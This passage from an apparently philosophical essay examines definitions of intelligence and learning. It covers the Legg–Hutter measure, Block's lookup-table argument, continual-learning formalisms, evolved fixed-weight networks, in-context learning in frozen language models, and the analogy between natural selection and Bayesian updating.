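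Ng's example of a deterministic model is more open to dispute than Ng suggests. Making a model deterministic only removes the randomness from its answers. It doesn't prevent in-context learning, so anyone who counts that as learning will say that the model learns. Elsewhere in the paper, Ng uses a small program that solves calculus problems by fixed procedures to show that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. That program would support the point about learning better, because it doesn't improve with use.

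A bigger problem is that the formula is too broad. A photocopier given ten Ghibli frames returns ten frames that are practically the same. Every judge gives identical items identical scores, so for perfect copies Δ is zero, the best possible result. Hardly anyone would call a photocopier intelligent, so the definition does badly on Carnap's test of similarity, although Ng accepts that systems which rely heavily on memory can be intelligent and describes a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Requiring the new items to differ from the originals would exclude the photocopier, but the definition would then have to specify how different they must be.

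### One score for all environments

Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by scoring an agent on a huge range of tasks at once. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so it could be a game, a maze or a stock market. The formal measure is

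Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where the total reward is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity as H in Chollet's formula. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

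Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Because simple environments have more weight, agents gain on average by expecting simple patterns.

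Suppose there were only three environments, whose descriptions are one, two and three bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist gets a reward of 0.7 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 |
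| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.6125 |

The generalist wins although the specialist is better at A. If the specialist's only good environment were C, its score would fall to 0.125.

Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in chess but does badly elsewhere, and chess has a small weight. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add no more than 2^(−1000) to the total. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that records which rewards followed which actions after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would lose every game against Deep Blue, but they conclude that it has the higher universal intelligence, because it learns simple regularities in a great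 many environments where Deep Blue learns none.

The simple learner has limits. In one environment, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. Because the learner keeps no record of its last action, it can't discover this, but a version that remembers two steps can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide or climb it. Resting for the first two steps brings rewards of 1/32 and 1/64. Climbing brings nothing on the first step, but the slide down brings 1/4 on the second. An agent that considers only its next reward will normally rest, and one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter use these examples to show that better memory and foresight raise the score, at least for simple agents.

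The formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) has no term for learning. Only reward counts, and an agent gets the same credit for it whether it learned what to do or an engineer built the knowledge in. Legg and Hutter still hold that an agent can do well across environments it doesn't know in advance only if it learns.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's H for every string. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and suggest estimating it by testing agents on randomly generated environments. They don't know how well people would do, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They consider it possible that some learning algorithms would come close to people or beat them. That would be surprising, because the definition is modelled on what experts say about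 human intelligence.

The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, since a description that is short in one language may be longer in another. Suppose the descriptions of the three environments take one, four and five bits in a second language. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, so the generalist scores about 0.42 and falls behind the specialist, which still scores 0.5. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they have no fully satisfactory solution. They expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in most environments anyway. It matters much more when comparing narrow systems, and most existing machines are narrow.

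### Measuring how unlikely a result is

Another way to measure achievement is to ask how unlikely the result would have been without the agent's efforts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind in 2008 and called it optimisation power. One lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by how much the agent wants them, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that happened. If all outcomes are equally likely by chance, then

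optimisation power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

Suppose the cleaning robot could end up in any of 1,024 places, and the charger is the best of them. If the robot reaches the charger, it has achieved the best outcome of 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it stops at the 32nd best place, 32 places are at least as good, counting that one, and 1,024/32 = 32, which is 5 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many places are at least as good as the one the robot reached.

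A single result can again be due to luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million has hit a target worth about 23 bits without any intelligence, so the measure is meaningful only as an average over many attempts. Brute force can also score highly, since a machine that tries every place in the flat will eventually find the charger. Yudkowsky therefore described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, a definition that accounts for the resources an agent uses and the variety of targets it can hit.

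Cost is at the centre of a similar measure in biology. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, treat intelligence as efficiency in searching for a solution and define

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the organism's search).

An organism that needs a hundredth of the effort of a random search scores 2. They apply this measure to amoebas, which navigate by following chemical signals, and to flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. Using assumptions meant to underestimate performance, they find that even these simple organisms search between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than chance. The scores range from about 2.3 to 21, or roughly 8 to 70 in bits.

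The upper figure is less impressive than it looks, because it depends heavily on which alternatives the random search has to try. Suppose someone knows the combination of a lock with three dials of ten digits each. A blind search may need 1,000 tries, and the person scores 3. With ten dials, the person would score 10 for knowing a longer number, which is hardly more intelligent. Similarly, a biologist who describes a flatworm with more variables gives the random search more wrong answers to try, which can raise the worm's score without any change in the worm. Comparing a system with the best simple rule anyone can think of would be more informative than comparing it with pure chance.

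The person at the lock scores the same whether they worked out the combination, read it on a note or knew it from birth. Likewise, we can't tell from an amoeba's score how much of its skill comes from its own experience and how much from its ancestors. This is an advantage for those who define intelligence by results, because they can compare an amoeba with a robot without first working out where either got its skill.

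All these measures also require someone to specify the goal. This is easy for an engineered robot but a matter of interpretation for an organism. Legg and Hutter point out that if the goal were survival or the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that researchers have to infer an organism's goals from its behaviour, and that different observers may reasonably describe that behaviour differently. They think such a description is justified if it leads to new discoveries, which is close to Carnap's test of fruitfulness.

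### Keeping both ideas

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, accounts for both present ability and learning by defining three nested levels of intelligence. An agent has immediate intelligence if it chooses the best action here and now, given what it senses, remembers and wants. Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout the agent's lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds much of the rest of what people can do, such as using language, understanding themselves and working with others.

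Under this scheme, a frozen chess network has immediate intelligence to the extent that it chooses good moves. It doesn't have full cumulative intelligence, because its learning stopped before it began to play. Rosenbloom regards such training as only an approximation to lifelong learning. People who disagree about whether the network is intelligent may each be right about a different level.

Rosenbloom's first level, however, judges a choice by what the agent knows and remembers, so it isn't quite a definition by results. An agent with very poor information could choose as well as possible and still fail nearly every time. The definition handles the game with the $10 notes correctly, because the player who says yes in the thirteenth round has chosen rationally. But a robot with no information about the flat could also satisfy it by turning left or right at random, since it has no reason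 to prefer either. Anyone who cares about achievement will want to know both how much the robot knows and how well it uses that knowledge.

Ng makes a similar division, between synchronic and diachronic capability, but does not nest the parts. Synchronic capability is how well a system performs at a given time, and over how many concepts. Diachronic capability is how well it moves from the concepts it can handle now to a new set. The terms come from linguistics, where they distinguish the study of a language at one moment from the study of how it changes. Ng classifies Chollet's measure as diachronic.

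These two schemes can disagree about a fast learner that currently performs badly. Suppose a new translation program's Δ falls from 0.40 to 0.15 within a week, while an older program's stays at 0.05. By Ng's account, the older program is more intelligent at translation on every day of that week, though the new one is probably better at adapting. In Rosenbloom's hierarchy, learning quickly isn't enough to reach the cumulative level, which also requires good choices. A learning program that nobody has run yet is fully intelligent by the identity claim, but it would have to show that it can already choose well to count as intelligent in Rosenbloom's cumulative sense.

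Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, separates an agent's success across environments from its acquisition efficiency, the amount of useful information it acquires per unit of energy. A trained system that no longer learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic says this doesn't make its intelligence zero. Yet his main definition describes intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system "to acquire, compress, and deploy" useful structure, and a system that no longer learns doesn't acquire any. Giving the two quantities different names and dropping the single definition would be more consistent.

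Splitting the concept of intelligence into present ability and adaptation, as Carnap split probability, seems to settle much of the dispute over frozen systems. Someone choosing a chess program for tomorrow's match needs to know how well it plays now, while someone choosing an assistant for a job that will change every month also needs to know how well it adapts. But the split doesn't help if present ability can't be judged from the outside.

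### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that intelligence can't be defined by behavior alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's machine uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour, in which one side replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

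The replies could be witty, well informed and consistent, but the machine only matches text. Block compared its intelligence to that of a toaster and credited the intelligence in the conversation to the programmers. If he is right, an intelligent system and an unintelligent one can behave identically, so no definition based only on behaviour can be correct.

This argument applies fully to the Legg–Hutter measure, Υ, which depends only on which action the agent takes after each history of observations, rewards and actions. If a table and a clever program choose the same actions, they get the same score. A finite table can't cover an endless future, but a large enough one can come as close as one likes to the score of any deterministic agent. This is because each environment gives a total reward of at most 1, so the reward still to come eventually becomes negligible.

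Legg and Hutter accept this. They say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Their answer is consistent and suits an engineer who wants a machine that works, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Block that a machine relying on such a table has the intelligence of a toaster.

Others reply that the table is too big to exist. It needs one entry for each series of remarks the judge might make, because those remarks determine the machine's replies. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table would need 1,000 entries for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. For the 27th turn it would need 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

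A more realistic estimate takes into account how predictable English is. Legg and Hutter report that people can guess the next letter of a text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. That number reaches 10⁸⁰ after 266 characters, or about 50 words, which a judge typing 40 words a minute would enter in less than a minute and a half. In an hour's conversation, a judge who types half the time enters about 6,000 characters, and the table needs around 10¹⁸⁰⁶ entries. The programmers could cover gibberish with a stock reply such as "I don't follow", but they would still need an answer to everything that makes sense.

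The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test by arguing that the table would not fit into our universe, so a machine that keeps up a long and open conversation must have a more compact way of producing its answers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson emphasises that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person can talk for twice as long without needing a brain many times larger. On this view, getting results without exponential resources may be part of what we mean by intelligence.

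This works only with limits on both size and time. A limit on time alone wouldn't exclude the table in principle, because finding an entry in a well-organised list takes few steps even when the list is enormous. A limit on size alone would exclude the table but not brute-force search. A very short program can play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game, although its first move would take far longer than the age of the universe. Under both limits, a system has to find or use short cuts, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

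Block knew that his machine would be too large to build, and replied that his argument was about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies, then anything with that capacity is intelligent, including a machine that could never exist. This is a serious objection to someone who claims to have captured what the word means, but it matters less for an explication in Carnap's sense, which only has to work for cases that scientists and engineers might meet.

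But some lookup tables are small enough to exist. Chess programmers have computed tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a machine that uses them plays those endings perfectly, better than any grandmaster. Anyone who judges intelligence by results within a narrow domain has to call this machine highly intelligent at chess endings. Aaronson's argument about growth doesn't clearly exclude it, because the game limits the number of positions and the table doesn't have to handle longer and longer problems.

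Testing a system more widely can reveal that it relies on a small table. Djordjevic gives a toy example in which an agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. One agent uses the rule "look at the first bit", and another stores all four combinations with their answers. Both are always right in training. Djordjevic then tested both in 1,000 environments with between one and four irrelevant bits. The rule scored 1.00 for success and the table 0.54, because the table had no entries for the new combinations. He designed the example to show this, so the result isn't surprising. A table with 32 entries would have covered every combination of five bits and scored as well as the rule. Each additional bit doubles the number of entries needed, but wider testing reveals a table only if the test includes more combinations than the table stores.

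A more direct solution is to examine the system's internal workings. David Dowe has suggested extending the Turing test to require that the machine hold a compressed representation of its subject, which excludes the table whether or not it could exist. Legg and Hutter generally leave resource limits out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. That is a good reason not to divide ability by brain size, but it doesn't rule out a minimum standard of compactness, which both the rat and the human would meet. But under such a standard, achievement alone would no longer determine whether a system is intelligent, since two systems with the same behaviour could be judged differently.

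Even with this concession, the definition wouldn't require learning. A programmer can write a compact, fast program by hand, as with the calculus solver, and it will meet Dowe's requirement without having learned anything. Requiring a system to show signs of learning during the test wouldn't help either. The entries in Block's table depend on the whole conversation so far, so a judge could teach the machine a made-up word and see it use the word correctly ten minutes later.

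## When a system with fixed rules counts as learning

Block's table could pick up a made-up word during a conversation, although its entries never changed. So a system with a fixed rule can appear to learn. This matters for defining intelligence by results alone, because such a definition may require learning without mentioning it.

Legg and Hutter's definition seems to do this, because it counts reward across a huge range of environments without telling the agent which one it is in. Suppose two environments look the same at first, but one rewards turning left and the other rewards turning right. An agent that ignores its past observations and rewards does the same in both, so it fails in at least one. To do well in both, an agent has to use what has happened so far to choose what to do next, which looks very much like learning. Legg and Hutter similarly describe intelligence as the ability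 to deal with possibilities that an agent can't wholly anticipate, and say that an agent must learn about the structure of its environment to get a lot of reward.

The argument has less force when the agent already knows the important facts. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best player always says "one" and never needs to look at the coins. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" is right in 64% of rounds and "one" in only 32%, so a player who doesn't know whether the coins are fair has to watch how they land.

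The opposite argument is that learning never changes an agent's rule, because a policy takes in everything the agent has observed and done so far. The cleaning robot that kept two estimates went from having no preference to preferring the kitchen, but its history completely determined those estimates. Its engineer could in principle list every possible history with the action the robot would take after each, and a robot that used the list would behave in exactly the same way without updating anything. For robots that explore at random, the list can give a probability for each action.

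AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, follows one fixed rule. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simple ones and to those that fit its history, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because the weights can't be computed. AIXI's rule never changes, but every observation can affect what it does next. No agent's complete rule ever changes, so checking for such a change can't separate learners from other agents.

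### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers on each turn. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.2. The agent's designer knows these figures but not which lever is which.

Suppose the designer builds in the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". On the better lever, the agent wins and stays with probability 0.8, and on the worse one it loses and switches with probability 0.8. Either way, it has an 80% chance of being on the better lever next turn, so it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 a turn on average. An agent that chooses at random earns 0.5.

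A designer could also have the agent keep score. A win on the left lever or a loss on the right one is a point for "left", and a loss on the left or a win on the right is a point for "right". The agent pulls the lever with more points. Whichever lever it pulls, the better one gets the point with probability 0.8, so the score becomes more reliable with more pulls.

| Turns the agent counts | Chance of pulling the better lever | Average payoff |
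|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50% | 0.50 |
| The last 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| The last 3 | 90% | 0.74 |
| The last 5 | 94% | 0.77 |
| The last 9 | 98% | 0.79 |
| All, after many turns | nearly 100% | nearly 0.80 |

The second row, "stay after a win, switch after a loss", is the counting rule with a memory of one turn.

The agent with the one-turn memory improves with experience, as the rough definition of learning requires, but all of its improvement comes on the second turn. The improvement also doesn't last in any strong sense, because a single loss sends the agent to the other lever even after a hundred wins. The agent that counts everything keeps improving, and its preference becomes harder to overturn. Still, it is hard to say that only this second agent learns, because an agent that counts the last nine turns also forgets everything older, and it would be arbitrary to pick a number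 of turns at which learning begins.

A longer memory isn't always better, either. If the levers swap places after 1,000 turns, the agent that counts everything has what is now the wrong lever ahead by about 600 points. That lead shrinks by an average of 0.6 points a turn, so the agent earns 0.2 points a turn for about 1,000 turns. The agent with the one-turn memory has one bad turn and then earns 0.68 points a turn again.

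### Learning relative to a set of behaviours

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make learning relative to a chosen set of basic behaviours, which they call a basis. They treat an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and see no real distinction between an agent and its policy. A learning rule σ selects one member of the basis after each history h. The basis generates an agent λ if some learning rule gives

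λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history that can occur. In other words, the agent always acts as the currently selected behaviour would. If some possible history leads the agent to act like a single member of the basis forever after, the agent can stop learning. If no possible history does, it is a continual learner relative to that basis.

For the levers, an obvious basis contains "always pull left" and "always pull right". The agent with the one-turn memory is a continual learner relative to this basis, since another loss can always make it switch. The agent that counts everything is strictly a continual learner too, because a long enough run of bad luck could overturn any lead. In practice, it will almost certainly settle on the better lever eventually. Abel and colleagues mention variants of their definition based on probability. Under a suitable one, the counting agent eventually stops learning,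 while the agent with the one-turn memory never stops and earns less.

But suppose the basis includes the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". Though the agent with the one-turn memory is unchanged, it now follows one member of the basis from the start, so it isn't learning.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment there are infinitely many bases that generate the agent without containing it. This includes an agent that always pulls the left lever. One such basis has two behaviours, "left on odd turns, right on even turns" and "right on odd turns, left on even turns". One can describe the agent as switching between them every turn, so it counts as a continual learner, although hardly anyone would say it learns anything.

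Their learning rules don't have to improve results either. An agent that switches after a win and stays after a loss is a continual learner relative to the first basis, even though it earns only 0.32 a turn. The rough definition requires a tendency to improve, so it excludes this agent. It seems better to keep that requirement and use the formalism only to specify what changes.

Abel and colleagues consider the objection that dependence on a basis makes their definition empty. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary reference point. They add that, in practice, engineers don't choose the basis freely. Someone who builds a neural network of a certain size can treat each setting of its weights as one member of the basis and the training method as the learning rule. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains the idea similarly, with fixed network weights as an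 example of a baseline behaviour.

This is a good answer for engineers, but it creates a problem for the claim that intelligence requires learning. If any basis is allowed, the claim is trivially true, because every agent learns relative to some basis. Anyone can also make a given agent a non-learner by including it in the basis. The claim is informative only if its defender has chosen a basis for independent reasons, such as which behaviours a designer could have fixed in advance.

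With such a basis, whether learning is necessary depends on the environment. In one of Abel and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved around a grid that had ten possible layouts of walls and rewards, and the layout could change at each step with probability 0.001. One version of the agent kept updating its estimates with a constant step size of 0.1 (the cleaning robot's was ½), while another gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept updating earned more reward on average, because no fixed set of estimates suited every layout. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising. In the game with two fair coins, by contrast, the basis can include "always say one", and learning could not improve on that.

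### Networks whose connections never change

In 1994 Yamauchi and Beer produced networks that behaved like learners although their connections stayed the same throughout their lives. This makes it harder to avoid these puzzles, as many people would, by identifying learning with a physical change, such as a change in the strength of the connections between neurons. Yamauchi and Beer used simulated evolution, which tests many networks, keeps the better ones and varies them at random. The networks had to learn short sequences of bits from a reinforcement signal. Blynel later extended the approach to simulated robots that had to gather and retain knowledge of mazes, though he put "learning" and "knowledge" in quotation marks.

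Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, took the idea further with a task based on experiments with the sea slug *Aplysia*. The simulated animal smells one of two foods and opens or closes its mouth. After a delay, it gets a positive or negative signal that depends on whether this was correct. In one environment only the first food is edible, in the other only the second, and the environment can switch without warning. Each neuron in the network follows

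τ_i · (rate of change of y_i) = −y_i + Σ_j w_ji · σ(y_j + θ_j) + s_i · S + r_i · R.

Here y_i is the state of neuron i, w_ji is the strength of the connection to it from neuron j, S is the smell and R is the reinforcement. The function σ turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1, θ_j shifts how easily neuron j becomes active, and s_i and r_i set how strongly the two signals affect neuron i. The constant τ_i sets how slowly neuron i responds. During the animal's life only the neurons' states change. But the neurons feed back into each other, so a brief signal can push the network into a new pattern of activity that continues after the signal has gone, and a bad meal can affect what the animal does at the next one.

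Phattanasri and colleagues calculated how well different strategies could do when foods and environments follow one another at random. Always opening the mouth is right half the time, and so is always eating one food and refusing the other. They count neither as learning. The simplest strategy they do count as learning repeats an action after a positive signal and changes it after a negative one, whatever the smell. This is the same rule with a one-turn memory that earned 0.68 on the levers. Here it is also right only half the time, because it ignores which food is present.

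To perform perfectly, the animal must combine the smell, the action and the result. If the first food turns out to be inedible, the animal should refuse it from then on and accept the second food, even before tasting it. Networks that could do this were slow to evolve. In early attempts, networks often lost the ability to respond to a new environment when the test ran longer than those in which they had evolved. The researchers eventually evolved networks with fixed connections that solved the task, and the best ones worked like small machines that move between a few distinct states.

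The researchers also evolved successful networks whose connections could change, and found that these didn't use the changes in the traditional way. They conclude that learning is defined by behaviour, and that researchers need experiments to find out which mechanism produces it. This seems right. An animal that stops eating a food after one bad meal has, by any ordinary standard, learned something about that food. A biologist who later found that its neural connections hadn't changed would be surprised by the mechanism but wouldn't say that the animal hadn't learned.

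A sceptic could say that evolution supplied both ways of eating and that experience only selects one. Such a network would probably fail with a third food. But the agent that counts everything also only selects one of two levers. Selecting between two options is a very modest kind of learning, and it becomes less modest with more options.

### The dispute about frozen language models

Large language models raise the same question on a larger scale. If you show a model five film reviews and label the positive ones "blick" and the negative ones "dax", it will probably label a sixth correctly, although its weights stay the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this in-context learning, though it doesn't train the weights, is a learning method because the model learns an answer from the examples.

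Richard Sutton disagreed in his interview with Patel. He said that a language model isn't surprised in any meaningful sense when something unexpected happens and "will not change" as a result, whereas learning would require an adjustment. Patel replied that models do adjust within the context. For example, a model working on a maths problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another. He asked whether Sutton only wanted this ability to extend over longer periods, but Sutton repeated that models don't change in response to what happens. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word already involves updating on surprise, Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

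The film reviews show that what a model observes can affect its later behaviour, so Sutton is wrong if he means to deny this. If he means only that a frozen model's weights don't change, he is right, but Phattanasri's networks had fixed connections too. A model that rewrites a program after an error message would be a better example than Patel's, because a model that corrects its own working has received no new information from the world. Even Ng's deterministic model could respond to such a message, because its internal activity depends on everything in the context.

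Under Abel's definition, whether a frozen model learns depends on the choice of basis. If each member of the basis is the complete behaviour of a network with certain weights, the model follows one member forever and doesn't learn, which fits Sutton's complaint. If the members are simpler behaviours, such as "label good reviews blick" and "label good reviews dax", the model switches between them as examples arrive, so it does learn, which fits Patel's reply.

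*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) analyses a simplified model in which the training text is a mixture of many tasks. It proves that, under mild conditions, a frozen model can efficiently pick up one of these tasks from examples, and concludes that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A statistician who fits a straight line to some points also identifies one line among all possible lines, and people call this learning. How good the learning is depends on how many possibilities there are and how varied they are.

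de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does fit the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how far it extends. That definition comes from a standard theory in which a method learns if, given enough examples, it will very probably make few mistakes on new cases from the same source. The experiments covered four models and nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model, according to *Is In-Context Learning - Learning?*, a blog summary. de Wynter found that models picked up regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the kind of case they met, and that their accuracy varied between tasks that were formally similar. He concludes that they have only a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

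Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They gave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, exact points on a curve and asked for its value elsewhere. There were always enough points to determine the curve, just as two points determine a straight line. The models were almost perfect on curves and inputs like those in their training, but did much worse on others. Naim and colleagues trace this to limits on the networks' outputs and to attention, which may concentrate on only a few of the examples. The models had evidently learned something narrower than a procedure for working out the curve. Such a procedure would have coped, because two points determine a line just as well when the numbers are larger.

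Other studies tested how models use the information in a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule gives another. About a third of the 17 models tended to copy. Most of the others followed the rule, and these were also generally more accurate. Copying the nearest example, like remembering only the last pull of a lever, often works but ignores most of the evidence. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings defined only in the prompt. Models with public weights struggled to use these meanings even when they had encoded them internally. The best commercial reasoning models couldn't use new patterns reliably either.

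*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn substantial new knowledge from a context. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the complete legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required working out laws from data or simulating an environment. A large share of the failures came from ignoring what was in the context. These figures are from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

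Dou and colleagues also gave a model the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them. Almost everything models got right must therefore have depended on what they had just read. Law students also learn this way, by reading a new legal system and then deciding cases under it, though critics can call it reading comprehension.

A frozen model loses what it picks up this way when the context is gone, unless someone stores it and supplies it again. One can reasonably require learning to last longer than that, and by that standard the model doesn't learn. But by the same standard, a woman who can no longer form lasting memories hasn't learned a new card game even if she follows its rules and plays well for an afternoon, and few people would say that she has stopped being intelligent. If her afternoon of play does count as learning, it is hard to see why a language model's use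 of a new legal system shouldn't.

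## Evolution as a learning process

When a population of bacteria meets an antibiotic, those that the drug harms least leave more descendants, and after enough generations most of the population resists it. No single bacterium gets any better, but if we treat the whole population as the system, this fits the rough definition of learning quite well. The population now responds differently to the drug, its exposure caused the change, and it survives better as a result. Some researchers go further and argue that natural selection and learning share the same mathematics.

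### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a dish holds 1,000 bacteria, of which 500 are type A, 300 type B and 200 type C. In one generation each A leaves one descendant, each B two and each C three. The next generation then has 500, 600 and 600 bacteria, so the shares go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. The replicator equation describes this kind of growth:

x_i′ = x_i · w_i / w̄.

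Here x_i is the share of type i, x_i′ is its share one generation later, and w_i is its fitness, meaning its average number of descendants. The mean fitness of the population is w̄, in this case 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7.

Now suppose a friend has picked one of three bags. You think it is bag A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. One ball in ten is red in bag A, two in ten in B and three in ten in C. Your friend draws a ball and it is red. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in, gives

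new probability of a bag = old probability × chance of red from that bag / overall chance of red.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share, or old probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Old share × fitness (1, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Old probability × chance of red (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| New share, or new probability | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

The fitness values are ten times the chances of red, but the factor of ten cancels in the division, so only the ratios matter. The match also continues over time. After ten generations, type C makes up about 97% of the bacteria, just as you should be about 97% sure that the bag is C if your friend draws ten red balls in a row, putting the ball back each time.

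Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed this independently. It doesn't require bacteria to have beliefs. In some other models, the players in an evolutionary game do the Bayesian reasoning, but here, as in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), the replicator equation itself carries out the update.

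Campbell (2016) argues in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* that any process that involves a Bayesian update is by definition Bayesian inference, so natural selection is too. This definition seems too broad. If you put £500, £300 and £200 into three investments that pay back one, two and three times the stake each year, the shares of your money change in exactly the same way as the shares of bacteria, but hardly anyone would say that the money has learned which investment is best.

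Harper and Shalizi more carefully treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. In the general equation, fitness can depend on how common each type is. For example, if predators look out for the most common colour of moth, a rare colour gives an advantage that shrinks as the colour spreads. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, the chance of drawing a red ball from bag C is the same however firmly you believe you are drawing from that bag.

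### What mutation changes

The investment example has no mechanism for adding a fourth, better investment. Living populations get new types by mutation, which the plain replicator equation leaves out. Suppose a tenth of each type's descendants mutate, split equally between the other two types. After one generation the shares are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, slightly more even than those Bayes' rule gives.

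*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) concludes that mutation breaks the analogy with Bayesian learning. It draws on *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017), which showed that selection with mutation matches a hidden Markov model. Such a model tracks something that can't be observed directly and may change between observations, as if your friend sometimes swapped the bag between draws. Iacovacci's conclusion is a little too strong, because people often use hidden Markov models for Bayesian inference. But the objection is reasonable for a constant environment, where the population behaves like someone who keeps allowing for swaps that never happen.

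His own proposal is that evolution is a process of causal inference, which means working out what effect a change has. When a bacterium produces a mutant offspring, the two share an environment and all their genes apart from the mutation. The parent can therefore serve as a control, like the untreated patients in a drug trial, and the difference in fitness is the effect of the mutation. For a constant environment and a very large population, Iacovacci proves that

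change in mean fitness = Var(w)/w̄ + E[w · τ]/w̄.

Var(w) is the variance of fitness in the population. τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring, counting those that don't mutate as zero, and E is the average over the population. In the example, selection raises mean fitness from 1.70 to 2.06. Mutation lowers it by about 0.01, because the fittest type has the most descendants and can only mutate into something worse.

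Iacovacci presents this as an alternative to seeing evolution as learning. But finding out what helps by trying it is also a way to learn, so he has arguably replaced one kind of learning with another. The comparison with a trial also has a weakness, because each new mutation starts with a single test subject. If the first carrier of a good mutation dies in an accident, the mutation disappears with it. Iacovacci's formula doesn't cover such chance events, and he leaves finite populations to future work.

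### Learning from fitness alone

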